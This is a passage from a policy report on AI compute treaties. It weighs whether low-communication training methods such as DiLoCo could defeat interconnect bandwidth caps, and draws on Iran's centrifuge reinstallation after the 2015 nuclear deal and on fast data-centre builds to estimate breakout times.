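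DeepSeek's own methods would close very little of this gap. With eight servers and 16-bit numbers, each value in a token's intermediate result would require up to 32 bytes of traffic per layer, two bytes out and two back for every server. With four servers and 8-bit numbers on the way out, it would require at most 12 bytes, about 2.7 times less. Overlapping communication with computation can at best halve the running time. Together these methods would offset a factor of about five, but the reduction is at least 29,000-fold.

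Critics therefore have a good argument from this case against mild limits, particularly limits on the wrong links. Slightly slower connections between chips do not prevent frontier training, and they would not delay a breakout at all, because a state with a hall full of networked H800s already has a working training cluster. But the case provides almost no evidence about limits thousands of times tighter. To train under those, a developer would have to stop exchanging a full gradient at every step, which DeepSeek never needed to do.

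## Can large models be trained with very little communication?

Since 2023, several teams have trained language models with low-communication methods, in which groups of chips work separately for a while and then share one combined update, often heavily compressed. These methods are the main technical threat to interconnect limits, which depend on training needing thousands of times as much traffic between groups as inference does. The methods work well with up to about 20 groups, but a frontier run under a strict limit would need thousands of groups.

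### How DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, and training proceeds in rounds.

1. All groups start the round with the same weights.
2. Each group trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H steps, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference adds up all H corrections in a set of numbers no bigger than one gradient.
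4. The groups average their differences and use the result to update the shared weights for the next round.

In symbols, with N groups,

w′ = w − α · [(w − w₁) + (w − w₂) + … + (w − w_N)] / N

where w stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, w₁ to w_N for the groups' weights at the end, and α for the size of the update. If α is 1, the formula simply averages the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds, which produced much better models than plain averaging.

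Exchanging one update every H steps cuts the traffic by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 steps per round with only a small loss of quality. But all the data in each round still crossed the network in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into pieces and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep computing, which lowers peak traffic as well as total traffic.

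### The largest runs so far

Google has published the best-controlled comparison. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, each once in the standard way and once in eight separate groups. At 9 billion weights, the model trained in eight groups averaged 68.0 per cent on text tests, against 67.8 for the standard model, and 55.3 per cent on image tests, against 56.2.

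*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulates training a 5-billion-weight model across eight data centres and estimates the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. Standard training required 198 gigabits a second, while the new method required 0.84, or about 105 megabytes a second. That would fit under Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 125 megabytes a second per rack, although 5 billion weights is tiny by frontier standards. The paper also reports a real test in which a 12-billion-weight model, trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, ran about as fast as it would have in one building.

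Google's main aim was to cope with hardware failures, so companies have a commercial reason to keep improving these methods whatever happens to treaties. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a standard run that could continue without faulty machines did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a run split into eight independent groups. Splitting the run could also shorten reassembly after a state has removed the limits, because the state could start with the groups that worked and add the others during the run instead of testing the whole cluster first.

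*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run. Participants around the world trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Up to 20 groups contributed at once, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The groups computed separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. Each exchange took 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024.

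Covenant's updates were small because each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average per weight was

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits,

which is 146 times less than the usual 32. The group kept what it had left out and added it to its next update. This may explain why two bits were enough, since Google's team, compressing in a simpler way, found that four bits barely affected the model's error on data held back from training, but two raised it by 32 per cent.

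Together, the compression and the 30-step rounds cut the data each group sent by a factor of about 2,200, compared with sending a 16-bit gradient at every step. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction when they proposed their interconnect limit in 2024, so the largest completed run is still within their margin.

The evidence on Covenant's quality is weaker than Google's. Covenant scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. *ImportAI 449* also rates Covenant level with Llama 2, a model from 2023. But Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the training data and methods differed. Better data could have hidden a loss of quality caused by the low-bandwidth links, and nobody trained the same model in a data centre for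 comparison.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger but much shorter run. The company Macrocosmos split each copy of a 100-billion-weight model across 16 A100s and compressed the intermediate results passing between them 64-fold. The system ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one data centre. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total, which is enough to show that the system works but not that it can produce a good model. Each chip also had a typical upload speed of 107 megabytes a second, about 60 times its share under Lucid's cap. The company 0G claims that its competing system, DiLoCoX, has reached 107 billion weights, but presents the system as a general framework, not a finished model.

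| Run | Weights | Copies trained separately | Training tokens | Steps between exchanges | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 1 trillion | 100 | Uncontrolled comparisons |
| Google's largest controlled test | 9 billion | 8 | 141 billion | 24 for each piece | About level with a standard twin |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 1.1 trillion | 30 | Near Llama 2 70B, uncontrolled |
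| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 3 | 1.1 billion | About 10 | None |

All of these runs are small. Covenant took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about half the 10²⁴ threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

### DiLoCo on the prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin included DiLoCo in their July 2026 test of an interconnect limit. They trained the 8-billion-weight Llama on their two machines, first in the standard way and then with DiLoCo, exchanging data only every 500 steps. Total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Traffic was a steady 2 gigabytes a second in the standard run, but with DiLoCo it came in bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second, with none in between.

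Those bursts were still at least 15,000 times the 10 kilobytes a second that text inference produced, so the alarm easily detected the run. But a hard limit of one megabyte a second would have slowed the DiLoCo run only about 20-fold, compared with about 2,000-fold for the standard run. At that rate, the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours to send, while the standard run's traffic would take 116 days.

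The test used two groups, a small model and the original form of DiLoCo. It is therefore good evidence that a simple alarm can detect simple low-communication training, but little evidence about whether it can detect the newer methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that further advances may allow training below the limits.

### A trillion weights through a thin link

Covenant's settings give a rough idea of what a strict cap would do to a much larger model. Suppose that each rack holds a whole copy of a model with a trillion weights, takes ten seconds per step and may send 10 megabytes a second. If the rack computes first and communicates afterwards, then

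slowdown = 1 + (W × b) / (β × H × t)

where W is the number of weights (10¹²), b the bytes sent per weight (0.027), β the cap (10⁷ bytes a second), H the number of steps in a round (30) and t the time per step (10 seconds). The rack computes for five minutes and then spends 46 minutes sending an update of 27 gigabytes, so the run takes about ten times as long as it would without the cap. A 58-day run would take about 19 months.

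The result depends heavily on the cap.

| Proposed cap per group | Time to send one update | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing, 125 megabytes/s | 4 minutes | 1.7 times |
| The example above, 10 megabytes/s | 46 minutes | 10 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 megabyte/s | 7.6 hours | 92 times |
| Scher and Thiergart, 125 kilobytes/s | 2.5 days | 730 times |

Lucid's estimate of a slowdown of at least 350 times was for a model with 60 trillion weights, which would not fit in one rack. On Lucid's assumptions, a trillion-weight model needs about 8 terabytes during training, which fits within a rack's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. If Covenant's method worked as well for a trillion-weight model, Lucid's cap would therefore do little to slow its training.

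The tenfold figure also covers only the data a rack sends. In Covenant's system, every group downloads the updates of all the others. With 20 groups and the same cap on incoming data, each group would need over 14 hours to collect the other 19 updates, and the run would be about 170 times slower. Google's system avoids this because a central program averages the updates and returns a single result. Still, the limit on incoming traffic matters as much as the limit on outgoing traffic, which is a reason for caution about the suggestion to loosen it so that models load faster.

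The slowdown could be smaller or larger under other assumptions. Longer rounds of 100 steps, as in INTELLECT-1, would reduce it to less than fourfold. But Lidin and colleagues say that exchanging so rarely reduces quality, and nobody has shown that their compression works for a model 14 times as large. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which proposes a looser way of keeping the copies in sync, describes DiLoCo's periodic exchange as still "bandwidth-heavy".

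### From 20 groups to thousands

The assumption most likely to fail is that the number of groups makes no difference. Covenant never combined more than 20 groups, while 200,000 chips, the number in Colossus, would fill about 2,800 racks of 72.

More groups mean a worse model for the same amount of computation. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can beat standard training with a few groups, but that its results get worse as the number of groups or the length of the rounds increases. Epoch AI estimates that a developer going from one group to eight would need 1.5 times as much computation to train an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 2,800 groups would need about 4.7 times as much. With the tenfold slowdown from the cap as well, the run would take almost 50 times as long.

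Part of the problem is that the groups' updates are almost perpendicular to one another, as Douillard and colleagues found. Averaging N perpendicular updates of equal length gives a result only 1/√N as long, which is 25 per cent of the original length with 16 groups and 2 per cent with 2,800. Google's team corrected for this by averaging the lengths separately from the directions. With 16 groups, this raised a small model's average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6 per cent, but the same model had scored 37.6 per cent with eight groups. The team expects larger models and more training text to narrow the gap.

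The amount of text per step creates another difficulty. In the example's ten-second step, a rack could process roughly as much text as each Covenant group did per step, about 390,000 tokens. Across 2,800 racks, that is 1.1 billion tokens per step, 17 times what DeepSeek used for V3. Beyond some point, larger steps waste computation because the extra text hardly improves the correction. If the developer kept to DeepSeek's 63 million tokens, each rack would finish its share in about half a second and spend nearly all its time on the exchange, so the slowdown would be about 200 times instead of ten.

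Epoch AI is more optimistic. It thinks decentralised training at frontier scale is probably feasible and that bandwidth will not limit its growth soon. Its suggested improvements to INTELLECT-1 would allow about 250 times as much computation, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The run of 10²⁷ operations used as an example here would still need about 65 times as much.

Epoch AI also finds that the computation used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. But it doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade, mainly because small companies and volunteers cannot gather enough chips. That obstacle would not stop a government that broke a treaty, since it would already have the chips.

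### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The large runs described so far are all pretraining, and later phases can need much less traffic. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate practice answers can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. According to Epoch AI, generating the answers took four times as much computing power as updating the weights.

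Small-scale fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, can also work with little communication. A common method called LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so the updates are small.

Limits calibrated to pretraining may therefore not cover either activity. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used small fine-tuning runs in their tests but did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they warn that an interconnect limit may not be effective against those methods. A limit could still prevent a state from creating a much larger model from scratch. But a treaty that also restricts improvements to existing models, as MIRI's draft does, would need another way to check what the chips are doing.

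### Results that would decide the question

The purpose of an interconnect limit determines how far low-communication training has to advance to defeat it. A limit meant to prevent secret training has to slow training by a very large factor. If hidden chips make up 0.1 per cent of the world's computing capacity, as in Plan A's optimistic estimate, a limit that slows training on the monitored chips tenfold still leaves them about 100 times as useful for illegal training as the hidden ones.

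A state that has openly quit will train under the limit only if that is faster than restoring the links first. In the earlier example of an eight-week run, the limit would have to slow training by a factor of less than 1.75. At a tenfold slowdown, the state would restore the links first, so low-communication training would not help it.

Better low-communication training would weaken permanent limits before it affected removable cables, because permanent limits take longer to reverse. If the chips lack fast links altogether and replacements take a year, a state that waits for new chips needs 60 weeks to complete an eight-week run. Training on the existing chips is faster if the slowdown is less than 7.5 times. With a fivefold slowdown, the state would finish in 40 weeks.

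Interconnect limits would fail as a barrier to pretraining if a team could train a model with several hundred billion weights across a thousand or more groups of chips while keeping traffic in both directions under a proposed cap. The model would have to match one of the same size trained the standard way on the same data, and training would have to take less than twice as long. The parties could respond by tightening the cap, but only until it interfered with ordinary services. A busy rack generating images may already send about 25 megabytes a second, more than the example cap of 10.

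Controlled tests with 50, 200 and 1,000 groups would support the limits if the loss of quality kept growing at least as fast as Epoch AI extrapolated, even with the best compression available. The tests could start with small models, since Google's 2-billion-weight model took only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to train, which a modern rack could perform in roughly 20 minutes. Splitting up the training may reduce quality less in larger models, so researchers would need to repeat the tests at several model sizes before negotiators relied on the results.

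## How quickly is removed equipment put back? Iran's centrifuges after the 2015 deal

The reassembly times in the earlier examples were invented. The best real record of how quickly a state puts removed equipment back comes from Iran's nuclear programme. Under a deal signed in 2015, Iran moved about 13,000 uranium centrifuges into a monitored hall, and in 2019 it began putting some of them back. It reinstalled single groups of machines within weeks. It never reinstalled most of the stored machines, because it had learned to build better ones.

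### Counting the months to a bomb

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Engineers enrich uranium by turning it into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, tall cylinders in which the heavier molecules drift outwards and leave the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so Iran connects about 160 to 170 of them by pipes into a cascade. Each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back, so enriched uranium comes out at one end and waste at the other.

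Breakout time for uranium is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, by convention about 25 kilograms. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units, and a bomb's worth takes about 5,000 of them starting from natural uranium. If W is the work still to do, n the number of machines and s the work each machine does in a year, the time is

T = W / (n × s).

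This has the same form as the earlier formula for a training run. The 5,060 machines that the deal let Iran use for enrichment would need almost exactly a year at one unit each per year.

The starting material matters a great deal because most of the enrichment work comes early. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* puts enrichment to 20 per cent at about 90 per cent of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium. Even enrichment to 4.5 per cent takes about four fifths of the work, which leaves a W of roughly 1,000.

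Breakout time in this sense includes production, so the AI equivalent is reassembly time plus the training run. According to an analysis for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, negotiators should aim for a breakout time long enough to detect a violation and then bring Iran back into compliance.

### What Iran took apart

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal combined several kinds of physical measure.

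The 2015 deal dealt with Iran's surplus centrifuges mainly by putting them in storage. Early that year Iran had 18,458 first-generation IR-1 machines and 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2m, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The deal left 6,104 IR-1s in place. Of these, 5,060 could enrich uranium at Natanz, the largest plant, and 1,044 stayed at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain where the deal banned uranium enrichment for 15 years. The surplus machines went into Hall B at Natanz, along with pipes, valves, vacuum pumps and the devices that control the machines' speed, all under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hall B was in the same underground plant as the machines that kept running, so reinstalling the stored ones would require almost no transport.

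The deal also reduced W. Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and the deal let it keep 300 kilograms of enriched gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) reported that Iran had shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium.

Workers went further with two items. At Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, they removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. At the pilot plant in Natanz, they took the rotors out of one test cascade and injected epoxy resin into its pipes.

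Iran removed the equipment quickly. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed on 16 January 2016, six months after the signing, that Iran had taken all these steps. Iran took another year to clear the remaining surplus equipment out of Fordow, according to *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal* (2017).

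### A year or seven months

John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from about two months to at least a year. Critics disputed almost every number behind this estimate.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, and Simon Henderson wrote for the Washington Institute that an IR-1 could do about 1.3 units a year, more than Washington assumed, which would cut the time to seven or eight months. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in an article carried by Harvard's Belfer Center that a bomb needed only half as much uranium as officials assumed. He said this halved the time to six months, and that Iran's remaining uranium enriched to 20 per cent reduced it to four.

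The dispute most relevant to AI hardware concerned the stored centrifuges. In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini estimated a breakout time of 7 to 13 months, the low end assuming that Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges. They asked why anyone would expect Iran to leave these in storage. Before the deal, according to The Tower, Albright had argued that Iran should ideally destroy its surplus centrifuges.

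Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended storing the removed centrifuges. Its author, who had helped write an American fact sheet on an earlier interim deal, pointed out that technicians have to install, balance and spin up each machine, and that centrifuges tend to break if technicians hurry. Iran had installed about 5,000 and then 6,000 machines in its two fastest years. At the higher rate, installing 13,000 would take more than two years, and inspectors would notice almost at once.

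Iranian officials described a much faster return. Heinonen reported in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had promised to restore the old capacity within 45 days. Heinonen found this plausible because the machines were intact and Iran had experienced crews. But Iran had removed about 11,000 machines from the main Natanz plant, and returning them in 45 days would mean installing about 250 a day. In its best year, Iran had averaged 16 a day. Later events don't settle the question, because Iran never tried to return all the machines at once.

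### The machines go back

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began breaching the deal's limits a year later. Each row below shows the centrifuges in place on a given date.

| Date | What happened | Machines installed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Before the deal | 18,458 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms |
| January 2016 | Inspectors confirm the removal | 6,104 IR-1s, plus a few test machines |
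| September 2019 | Iran starts reinstalling two test cascades of 164 machines each | Rising slowly |
| November 2020 | The first IR-2m cascade at the main Natanz plant starts work | 5,060 IR-1s and 174 IR-2ms at that plant |
| January 2021 | A second IR-2m cascade starts | 5,060 IR-1s and 348 IR-2ms at that plant |
| March 2021 | Four IR-2m cascades are working and two more are in place | About 1,040 IR-2ms at that plant |
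| November 2021 | Newer models begin to dominate | 6,290 IR-1s and 2,101 advanced machines at all plants |
| May 2025 | Last count before the Israeli and American air strikes | About 7,260 IR-1s and 14,700 advanced machines at all plants |

Iran reversed the lightest measures first. The deal had required it to weld the pipes of its test cascades so that the enriched gas and the waste flowed back together. On 5 September 2019 Iran's president announced that the limits on research would end. By 8 September, according to the IAEA (2019), technicians had changed the connections on two test lines so that enriched gas could be collected separately. At Fordow, where the machines had stayed in place, Iran resumed enrichment that November and was running all six cascades by January 2020.

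Stored machines took somewhat longer. On 8 September 2019, Iran gave notice that it would restore the pipes for two test cascades, one of IR-2ms and one of a newer model, the IR-4, matching the two it had put into storage under the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), crews were still fitting pipes when inspectors visited on 25 September but had already started to put the centrifuges back.

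A year later, inspectors followed one IR-2m cascade as Iran moved it from the pilot plant to the main one. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) gives the date of each check. The new pipes were in place by 2 September 2020, Iran had dismantled the old cascade by 27 September, and the machines were in their new positions by 11 October. By 9 November they were connected to the gas supply but not yet enriching, which they started doing later that month. Putting the machines in place therefore took at most two weeks, while connecting and preparing them took over four.

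Iran then sped up. On 2 December 2020 it announced three more IR-2m cascades, and the first was enriching uranium 59 days later, according to the IAEA (2021). *Iran Adds Advanced Machines Enriching Underground at Natanz* (Murphy, 2021) reported that Iran had six in place by 31 March. Iran had thus added five cascades, or about 870 machines, in four months. Most of them probably came out of storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) calls the return of this model a "build-back" and suggests that Iran was having trouble obtaining materials to make more.

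The crews installed seven machines a day, less than half of Iran's best earlier pace. But each IR-2m does about 3.7 units of enrichment work a year, so the 870 machines added about 3,200 units of annual capacity. Four months of installing IR-1s at the earlier record pace would have added about 2,000. A state that stores its best equipment can restore its capacity with fewer pieces.

These speeds are probably well below what Iran could have managed. It was pressing the other parties to lift sanctions, so it moved in steps and announced most of them in advance. A government racing for a bomb would have worked around the clock on all the cascades at once. *Coming Up Short*, by strategicsimplicity, estimates a breakout time of four to five months for such a case, assuming six new cascades a month of machines that do six units each. Iran's actual rate in early 2021 was a little over one cascade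 a month.

Stored machines also helped Iran recover from sabotage. An attack in April 2021 affected about half the IR-1 and IR-2m cascades at the main plant, but the number enriching uranium had almost fully recovered by November, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The institute found no concrete evidence that Iran was making IR-1s again, so the replacements probably came from Hall B.

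### Three reasons why the year shrank

Reinstalled centrifuges were the smallest cause of the fall in breakout time. The first large effect came from Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. In November 2020 Iran still had only the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges that the deal allowed at its main enrichment plant, but it had accumulated 2,443 kilograms of enriched uranium, twelve times the limit. Much of it was enriched to 4.5 per cent, and there was enough of this for a bomb if Iran enriched it further.

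Newly built machines mattered most in the long run. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) estimates how many of each model were in place in late May 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the yearly output at about 3.67 units for an IR-2m, 3.3 for an IR-4 and 5.25 for an IR-6, the strongest model that Iran used in large numbers. With the formula above, these figures give the breakout time that each change alone would have produced.

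| Change from the terms of the deal | Work left (units) | Capacity (units a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,060 | 12 months |
| Iran reinstalls about 1,170 stored IR-2ms | 5,000 | 9,400 | 6 months |
| Iran starts from uranium at 4.5 per cent | 1,000 | 5,060 | 2.4 months |
| Iran adds the machines it built by May 2025 | 5,000 | 57,500 | 1 month |
| All three | 1,000 | 61,800 | 6 days |

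The calculation leaves out the time needed to install machines and rearrange pipes, the idle machines at Fordow, and the small stock of uranium the deal permitted. Even so, its second row is close to the seven months Albright and his colleagues had warned of.

On the same figures, Iran's installed capacity in May 2025 was about 64,500 units a year. About a tenth of this came from machines that had stayed in place, slightly less from machines that could have come from storage, and about four fifths from new ones. Iran had removed 12,354 IR-1s, and the number in place had since risen by only about 1,150. Other stored IR-1s had gone back as replacements for broken ones. Over nine tenths of the stored IR-1s therefore added nothing to capacity.

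Iran kept improving its designs while the deal was in force. It could test small cascades of the IR-6 from the first year, and in late 2019 it installed seven models that its declared research plan had not included. The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that work on these models had continued during the deal, and that the only way to truly limit such research is to stop it completely. Mass production was harder. The institute estimates that sabotage in 2020 and 2021 cut Iran's output to several hundred machines a year, from a planned few thousand. But Iran recovered quickly. It had nearly 7,400 advanced machines in place in May 2024, according to the institute's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024), and about twice as many a year later, an average increase of 20 a day. It had never installed the old model that fast.

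When negotiators tried to revive the deal in early 2022, storing centrifuges could no longer return Iran's breakout time to a year. American officials had concluded that it would be less than 12 months under a restored deal, according to Iran International's *US Officials*. JINSA (2022), an American think tank, estimated six and a half months if Iran stored its advanced machines, partly because it could reinstall a few powerful machines faster than many weak ones. The Institute for Science and International Security expected five to six months, and thought Iran would have to destroy the advanced machines to restore the one-year breakout time.

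### Concrete, epoxy and bombs

Iran reversed the destructive measures much more slowly, if at all. In May 2025, over nine years after workers filled the Arak reactor's vessel with concrete, no reactor was running at the site. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported only minor construction work and an expected start in 2026.

The concrete does not fully explain this. The deal committed Iran to rebuilding the reactor to a safer design with foreign help, and Iran kept to that design even after it abandoned the limits on enrichment. It may have wanted enriched uranium more than plutonium. Salehi also said on Iranian television in 2019 that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the vessel. If that is true, the destruction that inspectors verified was easier to reverse than it looked.

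Nothing suggests, however, that Iran tried to clean out the pipes of the epoxy-filled cascade. By 2025 it was using the same test line and two others for small cascades of mostly newer machines. The destruction had permanently removed the old equipment but left the building, power supply and staff available for better equipment.

The record favours Brookings' argument for storing Iran's surplus IR-1 centrifuges in 2016 rather than destroying them. Brookings had warned that if Iran destroyed its spares, it would demand a factory to replace machines that wore out, and that legal production would then make secret production harder to spot. With thousands of spares in Hall B, Iran made no new IR-1s under the deal. Destroying the spares would also have gained little, since so few added to Iran's capacity later. The case for destroying the IR-2ms was stronger, because there were only about 1,170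 of them, they could have cut the breakout time roughly in half, and Iran could not easily make more at first.

Other states could also verify that the centrifuges were in storage only while inspectors had access. Until February 2021, the IAEA could confirm that the stored machines were still in the hall. Iran then stopped this monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed the agency's cameras and other equipment. By 2025, the agency said it had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had.

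In June 2025 Israeli and US air strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, removing far more capacity than storage had, but inspectors also lost access to the sites. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 13 November 2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. Nobody outside Iran can therefore say how much of the equipment survived or how quickly Iran is replacing it.

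### From centrifuges to chips

Iran's experience supports the view that removing equipment but leaving it intact with its owner delays reassembly by weeks or months. It also suggests that negotiators should worry less about the oldest equipment in storage than about the best, and about the factories and laboratories that could produce better replacements. Iran's reinstallation rates are less useful for estimating how long a computing cluster would take to rebuild, because technicians have to balance a centrifuge's delicate rotor, whereas a network switch slides into a rack.

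AI chips differ from centrifuges most in where they come from. Iran designed and built its own centrifuges, so new machines could more than make up for those in storage. Most states have to import AI chips and could not do the same if exporters refused to sell. Export controls would protect less against China, which already makes some of its own chips. Iran also shows that a determined state can improve its domestic industry under sanctions.

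Stored AI chips would also lose their value sooner than centrifuges. The IR-1 centrifuge is based on an old Pakistani design that Iran first tested in the late 1990s, and Iran was still running thousands of them in 2025. AI chips stored at the start of a cap might have little value a decade later.

AI training has no close counterpart to Iran's enriched uranium. Uranium at 4.5 per cent keeps its value indefinitely, and Iran could accumulate it openly for peaceful use with about four fifths of the enrichment work for a bomb already done. Idle chips accumulate no such work, and although a partly trained model preserves some computation, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would be only a thousandth of a 10²⁷ run. Under Plan A, which licenses frontier training, the proportion would be much larger, and a state that quit could continue from the latest saved model, much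 as Iran could have continued enriching its 4.5 per cent uranium.

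## How long a dismantled training cluster would take to rebuild

Nobody has taken a frontier training cluster apart and put it back together, so there is no record comparable to the one inspectors kept of Iran's centrifuges. The closest evidence comes from companies that built new clusters in a hurry. A few of their records separate the months spent on power and buildings from the days spent installing and connecting machines. A state that withdrew from a cap on training capacity would usually still have its buildings and electricity, so the installation time matters more.

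### Nineteen days in Memphis

xAI put Colossus into a dormant factory building in Memphis and filled it with standard racks that crews could install the same way each time, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that the company had been told to expect 24 months but finished in 122 days. Nvidia (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, adds that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Most of the other 103 days presumably went on the building, cooling and power.

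The 19-day figure may make the build look faster than it was. Nvidia published it while advertising its network equipment and did not say how many of the 100,000 chips took part in the first training job. Doubling the cluster took another 92 days, or about 1,100 chips a day. xAI also reports 276 days from groundbreaking to full size, about two months longer than its two headline figures combined.

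| Project | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Whole project, starting from an empty factory | 122 days |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | First rack on the floor to start of training | 19 days |
| Colossus, second 100,000 chips | Doubling the cluster | 92 days |
| Stargate, Abilene | Start of project to first 147 megawatts | 13 months |
| Stargate, Abilene | First chips delivered to about 100,000 running | About 6 months |
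| Meta, 129,000 H100s | Emptying and refitting five data centres | "A matter of months" |

The Abilene figures, for OpenAI's site in Texas, come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which also averages the times for 20 large American projects. Sites with their own power supply took an average of 13 months from start to first operation, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. For future projects the paper assumes 18 and 30 months, partly because the queue for grid connections has grown and partly because its sample may favour unusually fast projects. Colossus in particular used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits.

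Meta's project is the closest to a rebuild. The company emptied five working data centres and joined them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s (Meta, 2025). *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Meta's engineers had to move thousands of racks without interrupting the services that ran on them. A government in a breakout could switch off the old services, so it should be able to work faster.

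Installation is also getting quicker. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that over the previous year it had nearly halved its "dock-to-live" time, the wait between delivery and first use, for new chips in its largest regions. BTW Media says this includes racks, networking, cooling, power and testing. Microsoft gave no figure in days, but the trend suggests an experienced operator could now match or beat times from 2024.

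### Finding the bad cables

Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, call the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get working quickly. A noticeable share of its hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables malfunction, sometimes because dust from the building site has settled on the connectors. Other faults are in the software. In one case, the engineers traced drops in speed to a background program that was using up the machines' resources, and then found an error in the communication software's settings.

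Smaller projects give an idea of how long this work takes. *Three Weeks in Batam*, by an engineer who blogs as rikkisnah, describes three weeks of testing and repairing the network side of Oracle's first GB200 systems in Indonesia, after which some problems remained. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on training an open language model, reports badly seated cables and wrongly ordered machines in two new clusters. At the Japanese cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), engineers recorded 13 faults in the first month of full operation, five in the second and three in the third. They cleared most within minutes by restarting a machine.

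Individual racks take much less time. CoreWeave (2026) announced that it had validated the first rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. According to Mentat's *Six hours off the truck*, a short news digest and a weak source, this took about six and a half hours from delivery, but the rack still had to pass a 147-hour stress test. Operators can test many racks at once, so testing a thousand need not take much longer than the six days needed for one.

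A large cluster never becomes free of faults. If each chip's network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links can expect its first failure after

5 × 8,766 hours / 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

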